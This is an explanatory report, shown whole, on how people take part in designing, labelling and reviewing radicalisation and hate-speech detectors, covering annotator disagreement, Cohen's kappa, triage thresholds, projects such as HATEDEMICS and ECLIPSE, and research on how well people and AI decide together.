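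The remaining frame is about the mysteries and limits of algorithms. Some participants thought analysing large amounts of data might help separate people who are seriously radicalising from those who are only joking, but others doubted that a program could understand what people mean online. Participants found it unclear how algorithms assign risk. They also described concept drift in their own words, saying that radical groups may have moved on by the time an algorithm has learned their habits. A Bulgarian police officer thought no program could replace experience in the community.

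Van Oorschot and colleagues conclude that poor cooperation between these groups probably has other causes, such as legal barriers or a lack of shared information. This may be too hopeful. The frames are mostly shared dilemmas, and people who agree that privacy and security need balancing can still disagree about how to do it in each case. The project's survey found some differences between police and others in how far they accepted online surveillance. The interview guide covered surveillance and privacy from the start, so it is less surprising that everyone discussed them. The frames also come from what people said in interviews, which may differ from what they do at work.

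### The imam and the politician

One scenario featured a radical, homophobic imam. A Dutch Muslim community worker told the interviewer that the imam's words were very bad, but that those of Geert Wilders, a prominent anti-Islam politician, were "a hundred times as bad" because they affected the whole of society.

Her comparison matters for how a detector is built. If developers see radicalisation as a security threat from the margins, they will collect sermons and posts by suspected extremists and use mainstream politicians as the harmless comparison group, much as the QinetiQ team used politicians' quotations to represent the general public. The detector would then learn to treat political speech as normal and flag the imam. If developers share the community worker's view, they need examples of hostility towards any group, whoever the speaker is, and a measure of how many people each speaker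 reaches. A detector built this way would probably rank the politician above the imam.

Each detector could reproduce its own training labels perfectly and still contradict the other, so more data or a better classifier would not settle the disagreement. The community worker's frame is not obviously the right one for radicalisation detection either. A politician can do great harm to a society without moving anyone towards violence, and a police program that scored elected politicians would have its own dangers. Van Oorschot and colleagues recommend that authorities state explicitly what they mean by radicalisation. For a detector, this means publishing the definition and the choice of comparison group, so that people outside the police can dispute them.

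### HATEDEMICS and human-reviewed counter-speech

HATEDEMICS ran from April 2024 to March 2026 and helped people write counter-narratives to harmful posts. A counter-narrative responds to hate with facts or another point of view, without further abuse. It leaves the original post online, so it restricts speech less than removal does. bidt (2026), a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, reports that most people who witness hate speech do not respond to it. It suggests that language models could help them respond, but also sees immediate and long-term risks.

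Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy, coordinated the project. It intended the platform to serve NGO staff, fact-checkers, journalists, public authorities and young activists in English, Italian, Maltese, Polish and Spanish. The partners first defined the platform's requirements through desk and field research, according to CESIE, an Italian non-profit partner. *Hatedemics Conference Report 13th March 2025* (2025), from the European Association for Local Democracy (ALDA), adds that fact-checkers and NGO staff helped to develop material for the platform and to train students.

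The project planned for software to monitor social media, record hate speech and disinformation, and estimate what Fondazione Bruno Kessler calls the "HATEDEMICS risk". The software would then suggest a reply, and a person would validate it and have, in the words of the foundation's project page, "the final say on the posted content". The project also planned to assess automatically whether the reply had changed people's behaviour.

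This is a shared decision about the reply but not necessarily about the label, because an operator may correct a clumsy draft without asking whether the post was hateful. A false positive does less damage here than in police work, because the usual result is an unwanted rebuttal. It can still do harm, for example if an organisation publicly treats a sarcastic anti-racist as a racist.

Most of the available results measure activity. *REVEALED*, a hostile investigation on Winters's Substack newsletter, cites figures ALDA had reported by August 2026, which state that the system had processed more than 10 million messages, the project had trained over 100 frontline professionals, and hundreds of users had tested early versions. The users' feedback helped to make the suggested replies sound less robotic and fit real conversations better. This is a concrete result of involving users, but it concerns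 the wording of replies, not the accuracy of detection. As Winters acknowledges, the figures do not show that anyone sent 10 million replies or changed anybody's mind.

A tool that let operators find and answer hateful posts much faster would be useful to a small NGO. To measure the time saved, evaluators would have to time the same people on similar messages with and without the platform. Users' own estimates are weaker evidence, because people remember time poorly and those who like a tool may be more likely to answer a survey about it. But operators might reply faster because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, so evaluators should also count how often operators reject a draft or a label.

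### Classification, persuasion and enforcement

Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *HATEDEMICS wraps up, opening new paths against hate and disinformation* (2026) announced that the work would continue in the ECLIPSE project, which will adapt counter-narratives to individual users, including their emotions and perspectives. ECLIPSE began in September 2025 and has a budget of about €3 million over three years. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists its 22 organisations, which include Durham Constabulary, a British police force, and Italy's interior ministry. An EU programme on citizens' rights and values funded HATEDEMICS, whereas CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, places ECLIPSE under civil security.

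Winters objects that police and other authorities are helping to develop the tools alongside organisations that try to change people's minds, which blurs the boundaries between classification, persuasion and enforcement. She adds that even when a human approves a reply, it is unclear how the system selected the recipient, or whether that person will know that a publicly funded body was involved.

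Her newsletter openly opposes these projects, and she presents no evidence that either one has passed personal data to the police. But the objection also has a technical side. An NGO can reasonably choose a low threshold for a tool that suggests polite replies, because a mistaken reply does little harm. The function creep that worried the Dutch rabbi would occur if the police later used the same flags as leads. They would then get many false positives, because the threshold was not chosen for investigations.

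According to Winters, ECLIPSE's organisers say the project will address content that is already unlawful, will not monitor private communications, will include human review, and will emphasise counter-speech over removal. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *ECLIPSE* (2025) also promises respect for freedom of expression and privacy. VUB is responsible for analysing the legal, ethical and fundamental-rights issues and making recommendations at different stages of development. This timing is sensible because developers can still change a feature, although the recommendations do not oblige them to.

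The restriction to unlawful content would rule out a good deal of surveillance if the partners kept to it. *Introducing the ECLIPSE project* (Sabbadini, 2025) cites the Italian and German criminal provisions on racial hatred and incitement, which give the project a firmer definition than "harmful". But courts apply these provisions case by case, and a classifier can only estimate what a court would decide. The restriction also fits disinformation poorly, because much of it is legal. Personalised replies are difficult too, because a system that adapts to someone's emotions has to infer something about that person as well as classify a post. Human reviewers would also need to check this inference and the choice of recipient.

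### The people a false positive would affect

People liable to be wrongly flagged have almost no role in these projects. The British police study involved only the tool's future users and the researchers. Nowack and colleagues found no examples of bias while labelling their data, and they rely on investigators to correct biased results later. But investigators may share the bias that produced a label. If they do, they will approve the mistake and retraining will reinforce it.

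Van Oorschot and colleagues came closest to including such people, because they interviewed religious and community leaders, some of whom belong to groups that police have often watched. The community worker who compared the imam with Wilders could speak about the young Muslims she works with, but she took part because of her job. The researchers did not recruit people for having been flagged, and the interviews did not produce a detector.

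HATEDEMICS involved fact-checkers and campaigners, whom its own classifier might flag by mistake because they quote hateful claims to rebut them. They still took part as operators who would use the results. ECLIPSE includes Stop Hate UK, which can represent the targets of hate, but its list of partners does not appear to include a civil liberties group that would represent people accused of it.

A false positive may waste a few minutes of an investigator's time, but the person flagged may end up with a police file. That person has more reason to ask who can see the flag, how long the police will keep it and how to get it deleted. These are design requirements, and they could easily be missing from a list of 827 that came only from investigators. Platforms could invite users who had successfully appealed against a removal to take part in the design. The police would find this harder, because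 many people never learn that a program flagged them and so cannot volunteer. They would have to approach people whose cases they had closed, or ask defence lawyers and civil liberties groups to represent those flagged.

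## Who decides what counts as radical: experts and communities as annotators

People whom a detector might wrongly flag rarely help to design it, but developers could ask them to label its training data. A classifier learns what "radical" means from these labels, so labels from the Dutch community worker who thought Wilders worse than the imam would have produced a different detector from the QinetiQ team's. Choosing annotators is therefore a design decision, though developers often choose whoever is easiest to reach. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), three raters from a single team decided which Wikiquote remarks counted as extremist.

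If two careful annotators cannot agree on a post, somebody will probably dispute whatever label the detector gives it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that texts that are hard for language models to label tend to be hard for people too. Subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several models labelled similarly, but substantially less often on texts where the models disagreed.

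### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time, whatever they think of the difficult posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement between two annotators with the agreement they would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as before but handed them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

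Suppose two annotators read 100 posts. Both call the same 10 radical and the same 80 not radical. Of the remaining 10, each calls a different five radical. They agree on 90% of the posts. Each calls 15 posts radical and 85 not, so by chance both would answer "radical" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and "not radical" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. As a simpler measure, they agree on half of the 20 posts that at least one of them calls radical.

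Kappa tends to fall as a category becomes rarer. If the annotators still disagreed on 10 posts but agreed on only one radical post, raw agreement would stay at 90% while kappa dropped to about 0.11. A similar gap appeared in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), where annotators agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a tweet was a scam, but Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two annotators, averaged only 0.25 across languages. For sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50 overall, which is a useful comparison for what follows.

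### Posts in English, French and Arabic

*Beyond Dataset Creation* covers radicalisation detection itself, in single posts. Arij Riabi and four colleagues at Inria, a French computing research institute, describe COUNTER, a dataset of 2,650 posts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic. The posts come from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan. Most of the English and French posts are far-right, and most of the Arabic posts are jihadist.

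Each post has two main labels. "Call for action" has five levels, from negative to very high, according to how strongly the post urges people to act. "Radicalisation level" has six: neutral content, expression of radical views, use of radical propaganda, association with radical groups, dehumanisation of others, and calls for action against them.

A contractor collected the posts and labelled them under fixed guidelines meant to produce uniform answers. Riabi and colleagues call these the expert labels, but they knew little about how the contractor had worked. So they had two linguists on their own staff relabel the French posts and a sample of the English ones, under looser instructions that left room for personal judgement. Both linguists were women who spoke native French and fluent English. One was in her late twenties, of North African background and a practising Muslim. The other was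 in her early forties, European, Catholic and on the political left.

The agreement figures, for 2,624 French posts and 921 English ones, were as follows.

| | French, radicalisation level | French, call for action | English, radicalisation level | English, call for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second linguist | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| First linguist and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
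| Second linguist and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Agreement on the English posts was poor. The linguists were working in their second language and found the English posts cruder and more violent than the French ones, so either the readers or the posts could explain the poor agreement. Overall, the three sources also agreed less about calls for action than about radicalisation level, which is worrying because moderators are most likely to act on a call for action.

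On calls for action in French, the second linguist agreed much more with the contractor than with her colleague. The two women differed in age, religion and ethnicity, but with only one person from each background, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered, if any did. To test whether background explains the disagreements, researchers would need many annotators from each background to label the same posts.

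Some of the disagreement probably comes from the label scheme. "Association with radical groups" includes sharing a group's propaganda, which also fits "use of radical propaganda", so two annotators could interpret a post the same way and still choose different levels. Annotators evidently agree more easily when they are asked to recognise a group's slang than when they must grade how dangerous a post is. For *IYKYK*, doctoral researchers who study online extremists judged whether particular words would make them suspect that a speaker belonged to a given extremist forum. In trials of 50 words per forum, kappa was 0.76 and 0.79.

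### One model and several answer keys

Riabi and colleagues then tested how the disagreements affected a classifier, using the French posts and the call-for-action label. They took XLM-T, a 2022 language model already trained on tweets in many languages, trained it further on different versions of the labels, and tested each resulting model against three sets of reference labels. The first set came from the contractor. The second used the majority label of the three annotators, or a random choice when all three differed. The third used MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

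The scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Trained on | Tested on contractor's labels | Tested on MACE labels | Tested on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's labels | 65.7 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| MACE labels | 53.2 | 57.9 | 57.6 |
| Majority labels | 53.5 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
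| Every annotator's label as a separate example | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

The model trained on the contractor's labels scored 15 points lower when the researchers tested it on the same posts against a different set of labels. The best and worst of the three language models they tried on the French posts were only six points apart, so the choice of whose labels counted as correct mattered more than twice as much as the choice of model. A detector's published accuracy therefore measures how closely it matches the labels of particular annotators, and buyers should ask who those annotators were.

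The contractor's labels produced the highest score but are not necessarily the most accurate. Labels from one source that applies one rule, even a bad one, are easier to learn than labels that combine three people's judgements. MACE may also underestimate the reliability of an annotator who often sees something the others miss.

A moderator can tolerate a confusion between neighbouring levels more easily than a call for violence labelled harmless. When the team trained the model to predict a point on a scale instead of a category, its macro-F1 on the French posts fell from 65.7 to 53.2, but its errors stayed between neighbouring levels, while the category version made severe errors more often.

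*IYKYK* later raised the scores by first training XLM-T on millions of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and from a forum for incels, an online misogynist movement. It reports gains of 3.6% and 5.2% in macro-F1 on COUNTER, and material from an unrelated ideology also helped. Training on more slang can help a model match its annotators' labels more closely, but a closer match cannot show which annotators were right.

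### A test with invented authors

The Inria team also tested whether detectors treat some groups of people worse than others. Real posts rarely reveal an author's religion or ethnicity, so the team created profiles of fictional authors with traits such as age, job, religion and nationality, varying a few traits at a time. A language model without the usual safety training then wrote posts for each profile. The two linguists labelled the posts, with kappas between 0.40 and 0.54 on a sample of 300. Because the traits belong to the fictional authors, the test measures bias against people who post and not how an annotator's own background affects her labels.

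For each trait, the team compared how often the classifier labelled posts from different groups as harmless. In English, the gap between the most and least favoured groups was 46 percentage points for ethnicity, 45 for nationality, 32 for religion and six for gender. In French, the widest gaps were for job (60 points) and place of residence (55). Posts from different groups might differ in how radical they are, so the team also compared error rates among posts with the same correct label. On this measure, the gap for ethnicity in English was wider, at 68 points.

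These figures probably exaggerate the bias. Each one compares the two most extreme groups, and some groups were tiny, such as African Americans, who made up 1% of the English profiles. The linguists also noticed that the generated posts sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords, which could mislead a classifier more than real posts would. The results justify checking a detector's errors by group on real material before anyone uses it.

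### Fact-checkers in four countries

The AI4Dignity project, based at LMU Munich, gave more of the work to people outside the research team. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) describes its dataset of 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Thirteen independent local fact-checkers chose the sources, collected passages as they came across them and labelled them for €1.50 per passage. They also helped design the label scheme.

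"Extreme speech" means speech that pushes the boundaries of civil language, a much broader category than support for violent extremism. The fact-checkers sorted it into three kinds. Derogatory speech is uncivil but should usually stay online, while exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group. Dangerous speech, the closest to radicalisation, has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. The dataset has no neutral passages, so a model trained on it can learn to grade extreme speech but not to tell it apart from ordinary posts.

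In each country, fact-checkers labelled 2,500 of their colleagues' passages without seeing the original labels. Overall kappa was 0.23. The Brazilians agreed on 86% of passages, but nearly all Brazilian passages were derogatory, and kappa was only 0.08. Kappa was 0.35 in Germany, 0.13 in Kenya and 0.11 in India. Across the four countries, the second fact-checker confirmed 78% of the derogatory labels and 19% of the dangerous ones. The procedure may explain part of this gap, because a passage counted as dangerous only if it had an influential speaker and an audience with grievances, and the second fact-checker saw only the text.

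A disagreement between two Kenyan fact-checkers improved the scheme. They differed over whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, large ethnic groups that then held political power, counted as minorities. One said they did because most other groups were pitted against them, and the other disagreed. After discussion, the team created a category for large ethnic groups and had all the passages that might be affected relabelled. A majority vote would have hidden this problem or, with only two annotators, ended in a tie.

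In India, the second fact-checkers confirmed about 5% of the dangerous labels, but in the 2022 results a multilingual model called mBERT found 74% of the dangerous passages in the test set. The model had probably learned the habits of the people who collected the passages, including which topics they treated as dangerous, while the second fact-checkers had no such training. High scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that a model can identify dangerous passages.

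*Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025) tested language models from 2024 on the Indian passages. GPT-4o, given no examples, reached a macro-F1 of 52. A far smaller Llama model reached 66 after training on the fact-checkers' labels, and GPT-4o-mini, the best trained model, reached 72. Training on local labels improved scores more than using a larger model did, though current models might need fewer labels. The paper also reports a large improvement over the 2022 models, but this is harder to judge. The earlier team calls its figures for each category F1, but they appear to be recall, since a program that labelled everything derogatory scored 100 for that category.

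### Chicago residents and graduate students

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators from a heavily policed community flagged more than outsiders did. The study concerned gang violence in Chicago, so it is relevant here more for its annotators than its content. Two African American residents with local knowledge, one of them an outreach worker, labelled 1,851 tweets with images, as did two social work students who had completed a training programme that included a week of observing users on Twitter.

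The residents marked 13% and 20% of the tweets as aggressive, compared with 3% and 5% for the students. In about 95% of their disagreements over aggression, the residents saw it and the students did not. Interviews revealed some of the reasons. For example, the residents could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Nothing in the students' labels indicated that hand gestures mattered, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed this.

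The residents may also have used a lower threshold. Patton and colleagues point out that a missed threat could be lethal for someone a resident knows but is a minor inconvenience for a student, and that the students may have held back for fear of stereotyping. We cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the difference comes from the residents' better knowledge and how much from their greater caution. A classifier trained on the residents' labels would flag many more young people, some correctly and some not. Experts do not always flag more than non-experts, however. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that communities have reclaimed, cites earlier research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did.

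### What to do with a three-to-two split

If three of five annotators call a post radical, a majority vote records it as radical, just as if all five had agreed, and the disagreement is lost from the training data. The label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. If only 40% of a large pool would call a post radical, a random panel of five will still label it radical about 32% of the time. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) warns that majority votes may sideline minority perspectives. For example, if only the two dissenters knew the dialect used in the post, the vote would discard the better-informed opinion.

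A label of 0.6 preserves the doubt. In training, the model receives a penalty that depends on its score for the post, p:

penalty = −[0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p)]

This penalty is smallest when p is 0.6. With a majority label, the penalty is −log p, which pushes the score towards 1. A model trained on 0.6 can therefore give doubtful posts middling scores, and the organisation decides what to do with them. A reviewer would see this post if the threshold were 0.5, but nobody would if it were 0.8. However, the 0.6 label rests on only five opinions and gives a careless dissenter the same weight as a knowledgeable one. Treating each annotator's label as a separate example has much the same effect, and in the French test it produced the most even scores, between 56.0 and 56.9 on all three answer keys.

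Sending the post to experts costs more. Inria's annotation work took twelve person-months and €72,000. Developers could save money by predicting which posts need an expert. Patton and colleagues found that software could do this fairly well after only 50 examples of tweets on which residents and students had agreed or disagreed. However, the version that worked best needed people to first mark the guns, gestures and other objects in every image.

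Expert review may also change few of the crowd's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert reviewed 120 items from a TikTok hate speech dataset, including 39 on which the original crowdworkers had split. The expert disagreed with the majority on 14 of the 120, so must have agreed with it on at least 25 of the 39. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), three experts labelled 102 posts chosen to lie near the border between divisive speech and hate. They were unanimous on 63%, and one expert's labels were closer to those of a Gemini model than to either colleague's.

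The best approach depends on what the flag leads to. A label of 0.6 is enough for a monitor who wants a ranked reading list. If the police might open a file, an expert who gives written reasons is worth the money, because the person flagged can challenge those reasons. Whatever developers choose, they should store all five labels with some information about who gave them, because they cannot recover individual labels from a majority or an average. They will need the same records if users of a live tool send in conflicting corrections.

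### Local definitions and the law

The main argument for community definitions is that outsiders miss what posts mean. One Kenyan passage in the AI4Dignity data includes the claim that "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". A foreign annotator might read this as a complaint about a province. Kenyans know that the Luo are an ethnic group and can see the hint that the Luo deserve retaliation. Even specialists have this difficulty: in the study by Nikolaev and Mattheis, the four texts whose context Mattheis could not establish seemed to concern local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world.

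Models also have trouble transferring from one country to another. An English-language model trained on the Indian passages found none of the dangerous Kenyan passages in the test set, while one trained on Kenyan passages found 55% of them. In COUNTER, the classifier did better when each language had its own final layer than when all three shared one. Differences in vocabulary could explain some of these results, but they are also consistent with annotators in different places applying different standards.

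Labels that vary by place are awkward for anyone who has to act on them. The same post might count as dangerous in Nairobi and merely rude in Munich, and its author could not know which panel's standards applied. Community definitions can also cover more than the law does. Mahajan and Rangaswamy explain that the category of extreme speech deliberately includes material that meets no legal definition of hate. Extremist speech is not illegal as such in the United States, and the British government's definition of extremism does not make the speech it covers a crime. A police force that relied on community labels could end up investigating people for lawful remarks.

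Supporters can answer that the law varies by place too, so a single worldwide definition would apply one country's view to everybody. They can also separate labels from penalties. The AI4Dignity scheme recommends against removing most derogatory speech, and it puts attacks on politicians, the media and the state in that category to protect political debate.

Defenders of legal definitions can fairly reply that laws are public and courts can correct their use, whereas nobody elected the thirteen fact-checkers. Fact-checkers are also not the same as the community, and Maronikolakis and colleagues describe them as a gateway to it. Both of the Kenyan fact-checkers were men, although 396 of the Kenyan passages targeted women. Members of a community also disagree with each other, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* argues that simply combining the labels of in-group members does not capture their range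 of views.

Each side is right about a different part of the decision. People who know a place are best able to explain what a post means there and whom it attacks, while the law should limit what the police may do about it. Agreement among the AI4Dignity fact-checkers supports this division, since their kappa for the target of a passage was 0.69, three times the figure for how extreme it was.

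## Experiments in which people and classifiers judge posts together

Annotators determine what a detector learns, but once it is running, somebody has to decide what to do about each post it flags. Fernandez and Alani wanted people and technology to make these decisions together, but they did not describe who should see what, in which order, or who should make the final decision.

### Who makes the decision

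Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*, classify forms of cooperation by who makes the final decision. Most commonly, one side advises and the other decides. For example, a program labels a post as extremist and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. In triage, the organisation divides the posts between the program and the analyst, and each decides its share alone. Usually the program handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the analyst. In a joint decision, a formula combines both judgements.

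People can also decide in advance when the classifier may act alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) named this arrangement "conditional delegation" in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

Suppose a classifier assigns a 97% probability that a post praising a bomber is extremist. If the classifier is used as an adviser, an analyst reads the post. Under triage, the platform may remove the post without anyone reading it. Under conditional delegation, removal depends on whether staff decided beforehand to let the classifier decide on posts about bombings.

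### The two-threshold rule

Triage requires a way to tell clear cases from uncertain ones, usually the model's score. The procedure with two thresholds is as follows.

1. Collect posts with reliable labels, in roughly the proportions that the live system will meet.
2. Set the low threshold at the highest score that keeps recall above a chosen minimum, such as 99%.
3. Set the high threshold at the lowest score above which precision reaches a chosen minimum, such as 99%. If no score achieves this, do without a high threshold.
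4. Dismiss each new post that scores below the low threshold, act on each post that scores above the high one, and send everything in between to a person.
5. Have people read a random sample of the posts that the program handled alone, and reset the thresholds if its error rates have changed.

In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tested both thresholds separately at Google. Their data included 10,000 English comments that Google's human raters had judged to violate its violent extremism policy and 10,000 they had judged harmless. Some of the extremist comments praised a mass shooter or threatened an attack. The study directly concerns extremist content detection, but it covers single comments, so it cannot show whether a person is becoming more extreme.

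The team used PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that is now far behind the best models. They gave it the policy, five labelled comments similar to the one in question, and an instruction to answer yes or no. They used the probability of a "Yes" answer as the score.

A low threshold that kept 99.1% of the extremist comments filtered out 54.5% of the harmless ones. Lowering recall to 95.0% raised that share to 85.8%. The high threshold caught 41.5% of the extremist comments at 99% precision and 82.5% at 95% precision. If Google had used the stricter version of each threshold, people would have had to read about half of the 20,000 comments. No threshold reached 99% precision for hate speech and harassment, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to probable mistakes in the human labels.

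Half of the test comments were extremist, so these thresholds would perform much worse where extremist material is rare. The strict high threshold wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless comments. If that rate held, precision would fall from 99% to 92% in a queue where one comment in ten was extremist, and to 50% where one in a hundred was. At one in 10,000, as in the million-account example, precision would be about 1%. A police force or platform that copied a threshold from a balanced test set could therefore believe that it was right 99% of the time when most of the people it automatically acted against were innocent.

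### Google's live pilots

Thomas and colleagues also tried the model on a live queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. About 90% of the reports were wrong. For 30 days, the model judged a random sample of 2,700 items alongside the human raters, but its judgments did not affect what happened to the items. At 95.1% recall, it could have removed 41.5% of the queue.

This saving is useful but reveals little about extremism in particular. The team put all the policies into one set of instructions to save money. In its earlier tests, combining just four policies had reduced the model's accuracy on violent extremism from 88.1% to 79.0%.

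In another pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a policy, and the raters made the decision. Over two weeks and more than 500 items, their recall was nine percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the previous two weeks, and they took about as long. However, the raters had volunteered for the feature and there was no control group, so an easier mix of posts could explain some of the gain. Thomas and colleagues do not report how well the model alone would have done on these items, so it is unclear whether raters using the highlights did better than the model alone.

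The team also reread 100 comments from the violent extremism test on which the model and the original rater disagreed. They sided with the rater on 50 and with the model on 34, and could not decide about the other 16 without more context. Some of the disagreement arose because the policy called for caution about any mention of a terrorist group, while the model's judgments depended more on how the comment used the name. Sending disagreements to another rater would probably have corrected some human mistakes, but it would not settle whether a strict policy is a good one.

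### Rules that say when to trust the model

Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to write rules for moderating abusive comments, which overlap with hate speech but are quite different from radicalisation. Each rule was a keyword, and the system would report a comment if it contained the keyword and the model also classified it as toxic. For comparison, one group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the word, much like the rules Reddit moderators write for a tool called AutoModerator.

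Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. All but the comparison group could also see the model's verdicts. They had to write at least ten rules, and they earned a bonus for the toxic comments their rules caught, minus a penalty for the harmless ones. "You" would be useless as an ordinary keyword, but it was a surprisingly good rule for Wikipedia comments because the model was good at detecting when someone used it in a personal attack.

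The researchers used a model trained on Wikipedia comments and tested the rules on Wikipedia and Reddit. On Wikipedia, the model alone was more precise than the ordinary rules, and the model with delegation rules was more precise than either. On Reddit, which was not in the model's training data, delegation still improved on the model alone but not on the ordinary rules. The model alone performed poorly there, with a precision of only 58% even at a very strict threshold.

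Some participants saw a list of the words that the model relied on most, which was meant to help them write rules. They wrote rules faster, often by copying words from the list, but on Reddit their rules as a set were less precise than rules written without it.

An extremism monitor could use the same method to limit known weaknesses. Staff might let the program act on posts that contain a group's recruitment slogan but not on posts that name a town the group has occupied. The experiment measured only precision and the amount of abuse caught, however, because moderators in this design take no action on comments that match no rule. A team that protects people from attack would find it harder to ignore such posts.

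### Whether two judges beat the better one

The best general evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most had nothing to do with moderation. The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which allows comparison between tasks with different scales:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

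A small correction adjusts for experiments with few participants. If g is 0.5, the combination did better by half a standard deviation.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as "extremist" or "not extremist".

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier experiment. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better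 at knowing when to ignore the AI.

No published comparison shows which case applies to extremism monitoring. Google treated the human labels as correct, so its main test could not show the model outperforming the raters. Specialists may be better than a current model at interpreting coded language and local references, but a tired moderator working through short comments may well be worse.

The meta-analysis also has more evidence on advice than on triage. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

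Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), so more capable models have not removed the problem. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports triage, but other differences between the experiments might explain it. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. The −0.35 comes from the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone.

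### Recent tests on hate speech

A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which people and software judged extremist posts together. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts on online harms, including violent extremism. They observed that technical research mostly concerns automated detection and rarely involves the experts who do the work. The recent evidence therefore comes from studies of hate speech.

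*LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested a triage system for moderators who judge hate speech from another culture. Three copies of GPT-4o classified 171 posts, and people decided only when the labels differed. All three labels matched on 143 posts, which reduced the number people had to read by 83.6%. People judged the other 28 with 75% accuracy, compared with 43% for GPT-4o alone.

The models' unanimous verdicts were right on only 112 of the 143 posts (78%). The whole system therefore made about 38 mistakes, 31 of them on posts that no person saw. Triage keeps people from seeing shared mistakes they might have noticed, so the last step of the two-threshold rule includes random checks.

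*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examines how many reviewers such a system needs. In its data, full automation would either remove a great deal of harmless content or leave much of the hate speech online. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful. The researchers also simulated a system in which people review the tweets the AI ranks as most hateful. With the number of reviewers that platforms report, the system noticeably reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. The simulation has to assume how accurately reviewers judge, so it is better evidence about staffing than about accuracy. The results also suggest that the statement "a person reviews uncertain posts" may be accurate for only some of a platform's languages.

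Software can also help without giving a verdict. *HateBuffer* (2025) softened offensive wording and hid the target of a comment until the moderator chose to see it. Moderators took longer, but their accuracy and recall did not change significantly. This could spare extremism monitors some distress, though paraphrasing is risky when they need the exact wording to recognise extremism. In Google's test, for example, the model caught a friendly-looking comment ending in "88", a Nazi code that the human rater had apparently missed.

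### Independent and deferential reviewers

The detector in the million-account example produced 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Suppose one reviewer judges each flagged account on its merits, keeping 90% of the correct flags and rejecting 95% of the false ones. A more deferential reviewer assumes flags are usually justified, and so keeps 95% of the correct flags but rejects only half of the false ones.

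| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After independent review | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| After deferential review | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The deferential reviewer keeps four or five more correct flags than the independent reviewer but leaves 4,500 more innocent people under suspicion. The odds that a flag is correct rise by a factor of 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05) when the independent reviewer keeps it, but by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50) when the deferential reviewer does, so the deferential reviewer's approval is very weak evidence.

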